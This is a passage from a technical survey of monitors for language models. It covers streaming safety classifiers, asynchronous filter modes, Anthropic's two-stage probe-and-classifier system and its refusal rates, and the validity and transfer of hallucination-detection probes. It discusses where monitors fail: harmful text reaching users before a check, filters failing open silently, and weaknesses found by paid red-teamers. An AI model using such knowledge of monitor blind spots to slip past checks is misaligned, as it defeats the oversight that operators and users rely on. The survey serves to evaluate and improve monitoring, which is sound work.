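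An operator who doesn't know how the errors are related can still set a safe limit. The share of correct responses with an alarm can't exceed the sum of the 40 individual false-alarm rates, so a rate of 0.125% per entity (5% divided by 40) keeps that share at or below 5% however the errors are related. But if errors cluster strongly, this limit is stricter than necessary, and the monitor misses fabrications that it would catch with a looser limit.

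It is better to run the monitor on good responses of realistic length and count how many raise any alarm. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for safety monitors. It shows each monitor a growing response, piece by piece, and counts a false positive if the monitor flags a safe response at any point. Qwen3Guard-Gen wrongly flagged 45% of the safe responses in StreamSafe, the paper's own dataset. When it read the same test responses whole, its F1 was 95.3, which means it wrongly flagged at most about 8% of the safe ones, assuming both tests treat its labels alike. Some of the increase comes from using a model built for finished text to judge unfinished text, and some comes from checking each response many times.

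### Holding text until it passes

Yu and colleagues built the monitor SentGuard by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to judge unfinished responses. Software holds new tokens in a buffer between the writing model and the user, and groups them into chunks. While the writing model produces the next chunk, SentGuard reads the user's request and all the finished chunks, then labels the response so far as safe, uncertain or unsafe. The user sees a chunk only after it has passed. An operator can choose to stop the response at "uncertain" or only at "unsafe". Yu and colleagues mainly use the first, stricter setting in their streaming tests.

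Yu and colleagues call the chunks sentences, but their software also cuts at commas, and even at the point in a decimal number. In their timing test, a chunk has about 10 tokens. Take one version of the earlier email response:

"To get into your neighbour's email account, start by sending her a fake login page."

The comma divides this into two chunks. If SentGuard passes the first and flags the second, the user has read only "To get into your neighbour's email account".

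Across five test sets, SentGuard flagged an average of 90.5% of harmful responses within the first two chunks. It wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe responses at some point, ranging from about 4.5% to 15.2% across the sets. If a response has 16 chunks, as in the timing test, and errors are independent, 7.41% per response works out to about 0.5% per check. The true rate per check is probably higher, because each check rereads all the earlier text and is likely to repeat the same mistakes.

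SentGuard's checks add little to the total response time because they run while the model is writing. As long as a chunk takes longer to write than to check, only the last check adds time. Yu and colleagues replayed 160-token responses in 16 chunks at various simulated speeds, with each check taking 36 milliseconds. At 160 tokens per second, a chunk takes 62.5 milliseconds to write, so the checks add 36 milliseconds, compared with 576 if the model paused for each one. At 320 tokens per second, the model writes chunks faster than SentGuard checks them, and the added time rises to about 100 milliseconds.

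These figures measure when the response ends, but users also notice when it begins. At 20 tokens per second, the first token would normally appear after about 50 milliseconds. With the buffer, nothing appears until the model has written the first chunk and SentGuard has checked it, which takes more than half a second.

A buffer protects the user only if the monitor detects the harm in the chunk where it appears. If SentGuard needs two more chunks to detect it, the user has already read the harmful one. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that an operator can't withdraw text after releasing it.

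### Showing text before it passes

Amazon's Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service both hold text for checking by default and offer a faster mode that doesn't. In Bedrock's asynchronous mode, the user receives each chunk immediately, while the guardrail is still checking it. If the guardrail finds a problem, it blocks only later chunks. AWS warns that this mode can't mask sensitive information, because masking has to happen before the user sees the text.

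Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes a similar option, the Asynchronous Filter, which sends tokens as the model produces them. Microsoft guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters (roughly 160 words) of the offending text. In one example, a user asks for song lyrics, and the filter stops the response after the user has received text up to character 1,056, although the service had finished checking only the first 65 characters. Microsoft recommends that the application remove the text from the screen. This may be enough for a rude remark in a writing tool, but it doesn't make someone forget a dangerous instruction they have already read, and it doesn't work for an application that reads its answers aloud.

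| Mode | When the user sees new text | What the user has read when an alarm comes |
|---|---|---|
| SentGuard's buffer | After the check | Earlier chunks that passed |
| AWS, synchronous (default) | After the check | Earlier chunks that passed |
| Microsoft, default | After the check | Earlier chunks that passed |
| AWS, asynchronous | Before the check | The offending chunk and anything else sent before the scan finished |
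| Microsoft, Asynchronous Filter | Before the check | The offending text, possibly with several hundred characters after it |

Microsoft first presented this option as a feature for approved customers with suitable uses, because some harmful text might reach users (Zarfati, 2023, *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service*). It is now open to all customers. Customers who use it may lose the protection of Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment for any copyrighted text that the service flags only after sending it.

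Holding text back before release doesn't guarantee that a filter has checked it. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or takes too long, the request completes without filtering. The response still carries the ordinary success code, and the only sign of the failure is an error message among the filter results. An operator who counts every successful response as filtered will therefore include some that weren't.

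In every mode, larger chunks mean fewer chances of a false alarm and more context for each check. In a mode that holds text, they also make the user wait longer for each chunk. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default of one check every 50 characters for Bedrock agents, which means 40 checks in a 2,000-character answer.

An alarm can mark a passage instead of stopping the response. Microsoft offers both options for text that its source documents don't support. Its annotate mode returns the position of the unsupported passage, and its filter mode blocks the text. Marking a correct date as doubtful delays the reader briefly, while stopping the answer removes everything after the date. When Obeso and colleagues used their probe to stop short answers, they lost 55% of the correct ones. A monitor with many false alarms is therefore better used for annotation, provided the reader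 can check the passage and reading it does no harm.

### The two stages of Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's system reduces false refusals by making the first alarm a reason to look again. A linear probe reads the hidden states of Claude, Anthropic's model, while it writes. If the probe's averaged score stays below a threshold, the text goes out. Otherwise, the program passes the exchange to a second classifier, which Cunningham and colleagues trained from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It reads the user's messages together with the response, because some responses look harmless until a reader knows the question. The program then combines the two raw scores:

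z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the result is −0.25, so a strongly negative classifier score can outweigh a moderately high probe score. If the classifier gives 1, the result is 1.55. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier make somewhat different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the two scores were less closely correlated than those of two separate classifiers, and that combining them let through a smaller amount of harmful material than using either alone. They chose the weights for that comparison on the test data, which probably makes the gain look a little larger than it is.

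The savings follow from simple arithmetic. If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and a share q of exchanges goes on to the second, the average cost is

c₁ + q × c₂

An earlier version used a small language model as the first stage. This model needed about a third as much compute as the second stage and passed on about 10% of traffic, so average compute was about 0.43 × c₂, with the first stage using more than three-quarters of it. The probe reuses hidden states that the model computes anyway, so c₁ is close to zero. It passes on about 5.5% of traffic, which makes average compute about 0.055 × c₂, or about an eighth of the earlier figure. This matches the reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

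| Version | Computing cost relative to the previous generation | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation: separate classifiers for prompts and responses | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small language model, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final version therefore uses about one-fortieth of the computation of the single exchange classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, puts the extra computation at roughly 1% if the system monitors Claude Opus 4.

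### What the refusal rate leaves out

The 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. Such a deployment normally scores real traffic without changing what users receive, so the figure is best read as the share of queries the system would have refused. Out of a million exchanges, the probe would escalate about 55,000 as suspicious, and the combined score would lead to about 500 refusals. More than 99% of the escalated exchanges would go ahead.

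Anthropic calls the 0.05% a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the proportion of all queries refused. Calculating a rate for harmless queries would require establishing which queries were harmless. Even if every refusal was a mistake, though, the system wrongly refused only 0.05% of all queries. The rate could still be much higher for some users. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe by itself flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so chemists and biologists may meet more refusals than other people.

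The refusal rate doesn't measure missed harm, because every missed case is among the 99.95% of exchanges that the system allowed. Suppose 1,000 of the million exchanges were harmful. The system missed 500 of them if all 500 refusals were correct, and 950 if only 50 were. If no exchange was harmful, it missed nothing and all 500 refusals were mistakes. The refusal rate is 0.05% in each case. An operator can also lower the refusal rate by raising the threshold, which can only increase the number of harmful exchanges that get through.

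Comparisons between refusal rates need the same caution. Anthropic's summary reports an 87% drop from the original classifiers' rate of 0.38%. The drop is about a third when measured against the previous-generation system in the table, which had a rate of 0.073%. Both intermediate versions refused less than the final one.

Evidence about missed harm has to come from exchanges known to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues paid people to try to get past the system, and they found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. Testing of the version that used two language models had found five in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between one and two, so a single discovery doesn't show that the final version is harder to get past. It does suggest that serious weaknesses are hard to find. But testers trying to defeat the system behave differently from ordinary users,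 so the result can't be used to estimate the rate of missed harm in production traffic.

### Referring uncertain cases

Anthropic's program uses a single threshold and sends on every exchange that scores above it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitors for Google's models, describes a design with two thresholds. The probe alone decides cases that score above the upper threshold or below the lower one, and only the cases in between go to a language model. Moving the thresholds further apart sends more cases to the language model and raises the cost.

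This works only if middling scores mark the cases the monitor is likely to get wrong. Na (2026) tested this in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* with ResponseGuard, a 2-billion-parameter monitor that reads a request, a response and sometimes an image. ResponseGuard gives a probability of harm in a single pass, in about 68 milliseconds. Its error rate was 17.2% when it judged every case, and 5.5% on the remaining cases when it deferred the half it was least confident about. The error rate fell from 15.3% to 4.1% for text-only cases and from 20.1% to 8.4% for cases with images.

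The 5.5% error rate covers only the cases that ResponseGuard decides itself. If it decides all of 1,000 cases, it makes 172 mistakes. If it decides 500 and passes on the rest, it makes about 28 mistakes, and the other 144 are among the cases it passes on. A second reviewer who makes half as many mistakes on those cases would bring the total down to 100, or 10%. A reviewer who does no better than ResponseGuard would leave the total at 17.2%. Half of all traffic is also much more to review than the 5.5% that Anthropic's probe passes on, and people could not review it while users wait.

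Referral also requires intermediate scores. Na compared ResponseGuard with a monitor that took about 10 seconds because it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. That monitor gave 99.8% of cases a score of practically 0 or 1, so its scores gave almost no indication of which cases were doubtful and left little room for adjusting the threshold. When Na allowed it to flag only 1% of harmless cases, its recall fell to about a tenth of its previous level.

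Na also ran ResponseGuard after every sentence of a response and stopped the response when the probability of harm reached 0.5. This interrupted 95.0% of harmful answers and withheld 87.7% of the harmful text. Half of the stops came within the first 7% of the answer. The same rule interrupted 28.5% of harmless answers, so most of the answers it stops will be harmless if harmful answers are rare. With the threshold raised to 0.56, it still interrupted 94.3% of harmful answers and withheld 87.5% of the harmful text. Na chose these thresholds for early interception and expects systems that strictly limit false alarms to have lower recall.

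## What do the scores actually measure?

Stopping or flagging text when its score crosses a threshold makes sense only if the score has validity, meaning that it tracks the property it is named after. Monitors are trained on labels, so at best a score predicts the label that an annotator or a labelling model would give. Some hallucination detectors mostly track the length or wording of an answer, and this raises their results on several popular benchmarks. There is less evidence about safety monitors, but two of them tend to flag text before any explicitly harmful words appear. Even a monitor that reproduced its labels perfectly would miss errors that the labels don't cover.

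### Errors in the labels

The labelling model that Obeso and colleagues used missed about a fifth of planted errors. Such misses distort testing as well as training, because when a detector correctly flags a fabrication that the labelling model missed, the flag counts as a false alarm.

If labelling mistakes are unrelated to the detector's scores, they pull the measured AUC towards 0.5:

measured AUC = 0.5 + (a − b) × (true AUC − 0.5)

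Here a is the share of items labelled bad that really are bad, and b is the share of items labelled good that really are bad. With perfect labels, a is 1, b is 0 and the measured AUC equals the true AUC. If a is 0.8 and b is 0.1, a detector with a true AUC of 0.90 has a measured AUC of 0.78.

In *Does the Ranking Hold?*, Mittal and Mittal (2026) ran four detectors on two 3-billion-parameter models. The AUCs were between 0.69 and 0.89 on TriviaQA, but between 0.46 and 0.59 on TruthfulQA, which is close to chance. Mittal and Mittal attribute the TruthfulQA result to poor labels. Software had labelled the answers by comparing their words with those of listed answers. It marked about 60% of them as correct, although models of this size usually get fewer than 30% right.

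Bad labels may be only part of the explanation. Suppose 30 of 100 answers were right, and the software accepted those 30 and another 30 that were wrong. Then a is 1 and b is 0.5, and a detector with a true AUC of 0.88, about the average for the Qwen model on TriviaQA, would show 0.69. None of that model's detectors exceeded 0.57 on TruthfulQA. The labels may have been worse than in this example, but the detectors may also have done badly, because TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, which a model may repeat with confidence. Mittal and Mittal have not relabelled the answers to check. Their TriviaQA figures are also uncertain, because one model answered only 12 of 200 questions correctly and the other only 5.

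### Word overlap and answer length

Labelling mistakes can also raise a detector's measured AUC if the detector responds to the same feature of the text that causes the mistakes. This happens with ROUGE-L, a word-overlap measure designed for summaries but often used to label answers. It finds the longest sequence of words that appear in the same order in both the answer and a reference answer, then computes an F1 score from the fraction of each text that the sequence covers. Researchers commonly count an answer as a hallucination if its F1 is below 0.3.

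*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of how F1, a measure of word overlap, can mislabel answers. In the first, the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the reference answer is "1813". The model's answer is "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." Only one of its twelve words matches the reference, so the F1 is 0.15 and the correct answer counts as a hallucination. In the second, the reference answer is "24 episodes" and the model's answer is "23 episodes". Half the words match, so the F1 is 0.5 and the wrong answer counts as correct.

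When the reference is a single word, a correct answer of n words has an F1 of 2/(n + 1), which falls below 0.3 once the answer reaches six words. ROUGE labels therefore depend partly on answer length, so a detector whose score rises with length will seem to find hallucinations.

To compare these labels with human judgement, Janiak and colleagues had three people assess each of 200 answers that a Mistral model gave to real Google queries. People agreed with only 40% of the hallucination labels from ROUGE, compared with 74% of those from GPT-4o mini, a language model that received the question, the reference and the answer. Both methods caught 96% of the answers that people considered wrong.

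The 40% probably makes ROUGE look worse than it usually is, because Janiak and colleagues deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the language model disagreed. Measured against the language model's labels over the three full datasets, ROUGE's precision was 63% for Mistral's answers and 73% for Llama's. But the error is still large. On the Google queries, ROUGE counted 7.8% of Mistral's answers as correct, while GPT-4o mini counted 39.0%.

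Janiak and colleagues then tested existing detectors against both sets of labels. The table shows the AUCs on the Google queries. Eigenscore measures how much the hidden states vary across several answers, and eRank measures how many dimensions one answer's hidden states spread over.

| Detector | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, model labels | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, model labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
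| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.709 | 0.700 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.778 | 0.742 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.816 | 0.686 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.825 | 0.632 |
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 | 0.834 | 0.616 |

With ROUGE labels, counting the words in the answer beats every other method in the table. With the better labels, it falls to fourth place for Mistral and last for Llama. The headline 45.9% drop for perplexity on Mistral is the loss divided by the lower AUC. As a share of the original AUC, the drop is 31.5%. The change also depends on the model. On Llama, perplexity and semantic entropy scored slightly higher with the better labels than with ROUGE labels, averaged over three datasets.

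Answer length still detects errors fairly well with better labels, because wrong answers tend to be longer. When the prompt included five example answers, the average length of ten sampled answers had a mean AUC of 0.71 on Mistral, and only semantic entropy did better, at 0.73. On Llama, average length reached 0.72, behind semantic entropy at 0.77 and perplexity at 0.78. The length of a single answer, which needs no extra sampling, reached 0.69 on Mistral and 0.67 on Llama.

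Eigenscore probably measures much the same thing, since its correlation with length was 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral. In another experiment, Janiak and colleagues repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers without adding new claims. The measured AUC on the Google queries rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with four repetitions.

A monitor whose score tracks answer length could still be useful, but its score would be poor evidence that a particular long answer is false. An operator can check for this by computing the AUC on true and false answers of similar length. If it falls to about 0.5, the monitor's original AUC came from differences in length.

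The labels from GPT-4o mini are also flawed, because they count refusals as hallucinations. When the prompt included example answers, Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 Google queries, and these refusals made up more than a quarter of the answers labelled as hallucinations. A detector can therefore raise its AUC by recognising refusals such as "I don't have enough information", even though they contain no made-up claims.

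### Benchmarks that contain the answer

Even with correct labels, a test can reveal the answer. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) ran 22 detection methods on six collections of questions, mainly with Llama-3.3-70B. In four of the collections, the text that the model reads contains both a correct answer and a hallucinated one, whereas a live monitor never has the two side by side.

To measure the effect of wording, Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a baseline that compares only the vocabularies of the two answers, with more weight on rare words. It reads nothing from inside the model. Its AUC was 0.98 on HaluEval (general questions), 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical questions and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. An AUC of 0.96 on HaluEval therefore does not show that a probe detects anything beyond wording.

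Their own probe was in that position. It reads how the hidden states change between four of the model's upper layers, and its AUC fell from 0.96 on HaluEval to 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers. This drop is better evidence than the comparison with the baseline, because two methods can have the same AUC while using different signals. However, the rerun changed the source of the false answers as well as the prompt. ChatGPT wrote the false answers in HaluEval, and a model's own mistakes may be harder to detect.

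Having the answer in the input doesn't help every method. SAPLMA, a 2023 probe that reads one token's hidden state at a single layer, had an AUC of only 0.54 on HaluEval. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that the prompt in HaluBench contains no answer, yet SAPLMA and their own probe both reached 0.91 there. Both averaged 0.88 across twelve models. Most methods that need no labelled examples stayed below 0.70.

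HaluBench's wording may also contain clues. The preprint's results table gives the text-only baseline an AUC of 0.77 on HaluBench, but a diagram shows about 0.50. If 0.77 is correct, wording could account for much of the probes' performance. Other figures also conflict, such as the layer-change probe's AUC on the medical questions, which is 0.55 in one table and 0.89 in another. The broad finding that some benchmarks reveal the answer is convincing, but the exact numbers need checking.

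Hussain and Kantarcioglu also conclude that RAGTruth remains unsolved for methods that read hidden states. They report AUCs between 0.43 and 0.57, although their results table also lists one of 0.39 and one of 0.78. Their conclusion is hard to reconcile with the AUC of 0.894 that Rathmayr and colleagues' Grounding Probes achieved on the same dataset.

The amount of training data may explain the difference. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 RAGTruth responses and kept a fifth for testing, so their probe had to learn weights for 49,164 numbers from about 400 examples. RAGTruth has about 15,000 responses outside its test set. But 400 examples were enough on HaluBench, so the errors in RAGTruth may also be harder to detect. With only 100 test responses, a detector that guesses at random could easily score between 0.38 and 0.62.

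### Why equal scores can mean different abilities

Belikova and Rykov argue that a published score describes a detector and a benchmark together. They compare benchmarks by where the outputs come from, which failures count and what unit the scoring uses.

RAGTruth contains mistakes that models made while doing ordinary tasks. PsiloQA withholds information a model needs, so the model is more likely to invent an answer. HaluEval-Wild selects real user queries that tend to cause errors. FAVA-Bench inserts errors into text, and a detector could do well on these by noticing signs of editing that a model's own mistakes lack. Benchmarks that provoke errors also make precision look better than it would be on ordinary traffic.

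Benchmarks also differ in the types of error they distinguish. FAVA-Bench separates a wrong name or date from a wrong relation between two things, while many others only record whether a response contains a hallucination. Suppose a detector catches 90% of wrong names and dates but 20% of wrong relations. Its recall is 83% on a test where nine-tenths of the errors are wrong names and dates and the rest are wrong relations, but 55% on a test where the two types are equally common, and yes-or-no labels alone are not enough to explain the difference.

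FaithBench, a set of summaries, classes some hallucinations as benign, such as an unsupported addition that a reader would accept. Flagging these would lower a detector's score on a test that counted only unwanted errors, but raise it on RAGTruth, which counts unsupported additions as hallucinations even when they are true.

The unit of scoring can matter as much as the detector. Suppose one four-character date is wrong in an 80-character sentence, and a detector flags the whole sentence. The detector gets a perfect score if the test counts sentences, but a precision of 5% and an F1 of about 0.10 if it counts characters. Scoring by claim also requires deciding what counts as one claim. "The Eiffel Tower, finished in 1889, stands in Lyon" is wrong as a single claim, but half right if the software splits it into a date and a place.

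Annotators also disagree about where an error starts and ends. Belikova and Rykov used 154 English examples from Mu-SHROOM, which keeps each annotator's markings separate. They treated one annotator as the detector and scored that person against the others. When a majority of the others decided which characters were wrong, the average F1 was 0.65 for characters but 0.29 for exactly matching spans. A detector with an exact-match F1 of 0.29 would therefore look poor even if it agreed with the annotators about as well as they agree with each other.

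A more forgiving metric doesn't solve this. Belikova and Rykov propose one that gives full credit for a flag anywhere inside a marked passage. When they tested it with an artificial detector that flagged a single character in each passage, the detector covered 3.1% of the marked text and received a perfect score. They recommend reporting their metric beside one that measures how much of the passage the detector found.

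The paper explains why scores can diverge, but it doesn't measure by how much, because it doesn't run the same detectors across different benchmarks. If two vendors each report an F1 of 0.80, a buyer can't use those scores to compare their products unless both vendors used the same data, labels, unit and metric.

### Alarms that come before the harm

*NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports F1 scores for 14 existing safety monitors. None scored above 64 on responses from the SafeRLHF dataset, but nine scored above 80 on BeaverTails. A difference in what the datasets count as unsafe would explain this gap, though Fang and colleagues did not test that explanation.

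Fang and colleagues tested whether monitors respond to harm when it appears. In 300 responses whose unsafe passages were easy to locate, annotators marked each token that contained explicitly dangerous content. The researchers then compared the position of the first marked token with the point where Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor each first raised an alarm, measuring both as a share of the response's length. Both monitors' alarms clustered much nearer the beginning than the marked tokens did.

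Fang and colleagues conclude that these monitors react to keywords. In the earlier example about the neighbour's email, a monitor would flag the response at "email account", whether it went on to recommend a fake login page or asking for permission.

The finding is compatible with the Qwen Team's own timing test, which checked only whether the first flag fell within the right sentence. A flag at the start of a sentence would pass that test, but it would count as early if the annotators had marked only the dangerous words at the sentence's end.

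Some monitors, such as StreamGuard, are meant to forecast harm, so an alarm before the first harmful word can be what their developers wanted. But Fang and colleagues did not include StreamGuard in this test, and early alarms are harder to defend for Qwen3Guard-Stream, because an alarm before the harm appears counts as a mistake under its own training labels. For the Streaming Content Monitor, an alarm at "neighbour's" may be a correct prediction of a crude label.

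A better test to separate forecasting from keyword matching would use openings that contain the same alarming words but lead to harm at different rates. A forecasting monitor should give higher scores to the openings that lead to harm more often, while a keyword matcher would score them all alike. Keywords can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3Guard-Stream seldom flagged the harmless but unsafe-sounding responses in the tests by Kavumba and colleagues. But it made more mistakes on the sensitive exchanges in the *FreoStream* tests, so words may still have some influence.

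The timing test also has limits. It compares the overall distribution of alarms with the distribution of marked tokens, without matching them response by response. Suppose harm begins 10% of the way through one response and 60% of the way through another. A monitor that raised its alarms at 60% and 10% respectively would match the distribution perfectly and be wrong both times. The test also uses only responses with clearly located harm, so it leaves out cases where harm builds up gradually.

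Fang and colleagues were also promoting their own monitor, NExT-Guard, whose alarms followed the marked positions more closely. It separates the hidden states of an existing guard model into thousands of features and keeps the few, typically 32, that best distinguish unsafe examples from safe ones. It selects them using each feature's highest value anywhere in a response, on the grounds that specific keywords or short phrases often trigger risk. NExT-Guard may therefore be open to some of the same criticism.

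### What the scores miss by design

Even with better labels and fairer benchmarks, entropy would still be a poor guide to errors that a model makes with confidence. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, studied such errors in models that operate software tools. For example, a user might ask for a flight to Sydney without giving a date, and the model might book one for a date it made up. The models often gave such invented values a probability above 80%, and repeated samples tended to agree. On tools that were new to the model but similar to those used in training, semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.64.

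Vijayvargiya and Lokesh trained a detector that reads the model's hidden states, and it reached 0.97 on the same tasks. It can recognise a made-up answer even when the output looks confident, but they say it works only if the hidden states indicate that information is missing. If a model has learned a popular myth as fact, its hidden states may contain no such signal.

On TruthfulQA, Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested a method that samples ten answers and measures how much the hidden states vary. Its AUC was 0.27, so it gave the true answer a higher hallucination score than the false one in nearly three-quarters of true-false pairs. They attribute this to the model repeating myths with little variation. SAPLMA, a probe trained on labelled answers, reached 0.75, but the text-only baseline reached 0.69 on the same questions. This is only weak evidence that a probe can recognise a false belief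 from the hidden states.

Omissions are a separate problem because a score applies only to text the model wrote. Suppose a leaflet tells patients to take a medicine with food and never with alcohol, and a model summarizes it as "Take this medicine with food." The source supports every word, so a monitor that checks each token should give them all low scores, and there is no token to score for the missing warning. Belikova and Rykov describe the error types in more than a dozen benchmarks, and none of the types they name is an omission. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh exclude omitted values, which occurred in fewer than 0.2% of their runs, from their definition of hallucination. Detecting an omission would require a separate check with a list of what the answer has to include.

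A monitor of names and dates can also miss a false relation between real entities, as Obeso and colleagues warn about their own probe. For example, "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1903" contains a real person, a real prize and a year in which she won a Nobel Prize, but the 1903 prize was for physics. She won the chemistry prize in 1911. A monitor that compares whole claims with a reliable source is more likely to catch this kind of error, provided the source covers the relation.

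Harm can depend on who is reading. Advice to drink only water for a day may be acceptable for a healthy adult and dangerous for someone who takes insulin. A monitor that reads the whole conversation can take the insulin into account if the user has mentioned it. Otherwise, the advice gets the same score for both readers. The annotators who labelled the training data didn't know who the reader would be either, so they labelled text "safe" based on whatever reader they had in mind.

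## Do the scores hold up on new subjects, new models and changed systems?

A monitor can be much less accurate on new material than on the data its developers used to measure its published accuracy. In some studies, hallucination probes fell to chance on a second dataset, while in others they lost only a few points of AUC. Much of this difference comes from how the researchers trained the probes and what they counted as a hallucination. Safety monitors can also fail on long inputs or raise more false alarms for unfamiliar users. An operator who changes the model, the documents or the users therefore has to test the monitor again.

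### Probes that fall to chance

The most pessimistic results come from *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained detectors on RAGTruth's document-based answers and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Each detector read the internal signals of the model that wrote the answers. With Llama 2 7B, a linear probe's AUC fell from 0.80 on RAGTruth to 0.51 on SQuAD. The other detectors scored between 0.48 and 0.55 on SQuAD. Training on SQuAD and testing on RAGTruth gave AUCs of 0.45 to 0.50.

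The AUC of 0.80 overstates how well the probe detects unsupported content. In RAGTruth, Llama 2 7B wrote unsupported content in 86% of its business descriptions, compared with 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. Dubanowska and colleagues tested a rule that flags every business description and nothing else. It had an AUC of 0.71, about the same as two published probes. A probe can easily learn this rule because the business data has a distinctive format, which a linear probe recognized perfectly from the hidden states. Within each task, the linear probe's AUC was only 0.64 to 0.69, so moving to SQuAD lowered it by about 0.15 rather than 0.28.

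The probes may also be better at telling right SQuAD answers from wrong ones than the results show. In many of the paper's results, a probe's AUC and recall are almost identical, which suggests that the researchers computed AUC from yes-or-no verdicts instead of scores. If a probe scored every SQuAD answer above the threshold, its AUC computed this way would be 0.5, even if the wrong answers had the highest scores. A new threshold could help in that case, but not if the probe ranks answers at random.

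In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) also found poor transfer between subjects. They trained classifiers on the activity of individual neurons in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The average AUC was 0.78 on the subject used for training and 0.56 on the other five. But they counted any wrong answer to a test question as a hallucination, including misjudging the tone of a sentence about finance or missing a security flaw in code. These mistakes have little in common with inventing a date, so there is no obvious reason to expect a detector trained on one kind to recognize another.

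Mrykhin and Malykh trained their PEP method and an ordinary linear probe on two of their three question sets and tested them on the third. Neither transferred reliably, which they attribute to differences in answer format and type of error.

### Why other studies report better transfer

Rathmayr and colleagues trained their Grounding Probes only on RAGTruth and tested them on HaluEval, where the probes did well on questions but much less well on dialogue and summaries. In *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026), probes trained on trivia questions scored 5 to 16 percentage points below probes trained on the test subject itself. Obeso and colleagues' probes, trained mainly on invented names and dates, also worked on medical questions and mathematics.

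The table compares the three studies whose designs differ most:

| Study | Training data | Test data | What counts as a hallucination | AUC on familiar data | AUC on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubanowska and colleagues, linear probe | RAGTruth answers by one model | SQuAD answers by the same model | Unsupported text in training; an answer that a judge model rejects in testing | 0.64–0.69 within each task | 0.51 |
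| Vaddi and Vaddi | 1,000 questions on one subject | Questions on five other subjects | Any wrong answer | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Rathmayr and colleagues | 15,090 RAGTruth responses by six models | HaluEval | Unsupported text in training; HaluEval's own labels in testing | 0.86–0.87 for questions, 0.77–0.84 for summaries | 0.84–0.94 for questions, 0.68–0.80 for dialogue, 0.64–0.70 for summaries |

Limited training data probably explains part of the conflict. RAGTruth's training portion contains only about 2,500 responses from any one model, while a linear probe on Llama 2 7B has 4,096 weights, so the probe can fit those responses almost perfectly without learning anything that applies to other data. Rathmayr and colleagues found this problem even when they trained on all 15,090 responses. One of their probes, with default settings, had an AUC of 0.9995 on its training data and only 0.80 on test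 responses. Reducing each hidden state to 512 numbers before training raised the test AUC to 0.89. Vaddi and Vaddi had even less data relative to the number of inputs, with 1,000 questions per subject and more than 300,000 neurons to choose from.

Results also depend on which tokens' hidden states a probe reads. Dubanowska and colleagues' linear probe read only the last token of each answer. Rathmayr and colleagues averaged over the whole response, which in their comparison gave an AUC 0.10 to 0.12 higher than reading the second-last token.

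They also tested the effect of changing the definition. They trained probes to predict whether an answer to a question was wrong, without giving them a source document, and then tested them on RAGTruth's unsupported text. The AUC was 0.64 to 0.72, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 for probes trained on RAGTruth's own labels. Other settings changed at the same time and account for some of that gap. But the probes trained on wrong answers still scored well above chance, so a change of definition alone doesn't explain results near 0.5.

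The good result on HaluEval's questions also needs some caution. Hussain and Kantarcioglu showed that wording alone can reveal which of HaluEval's answers are false. A probe trained on RAGTruth could benefit from the same clues if RAGTruth also contains them.

These differences probably explain most of the conflict. The probes that fell to chance had few training examples, and the researchers changed the subject and the kind of error together. But the differences don't explain all of it, because Rathmayr and colleagues' probes were trained on thousands of summaries and still lost 0.10 to 0.17 AUC on HaluEval's summaries. None of these studies varied the subject, the definition and the amount of data separately. A company can't assume from any of them that a probe trained on news summaries will work on its insurance contracts.

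### Reading another model's text

The claim that a probe "works on a new model" can mean that a probe trained on one model's hidden states also works on another's, or that it works on its original model when that model processes text written by a different one.

A probe trained on one model usually fails on another. *CHORD* (2026) describes a small test on three models, in which three kinds of detector trained on one model's hidden states did little better than chance on another's. The models each had about 8 billion parameters and hidden states of the same length, so the detectors could run without modification. But two models can represent the same information in different ways, so the weights that detect it in one may be meaningless in the other.

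Probes work much better when they read another model's text, as Obeso and colleagues showed. Rathmayr and colleagues retrained their probe without the text from one of the six models that wrote RAGTruth's responses, and also without the prompts used to test it on that model. AUC changed by −0.003 on average, and they estimate that leaving out a model lowers it by at most about 0.02. All six models date from 2023, so the test doesn't show how the probe would handle the subtler errors that newer models may make.

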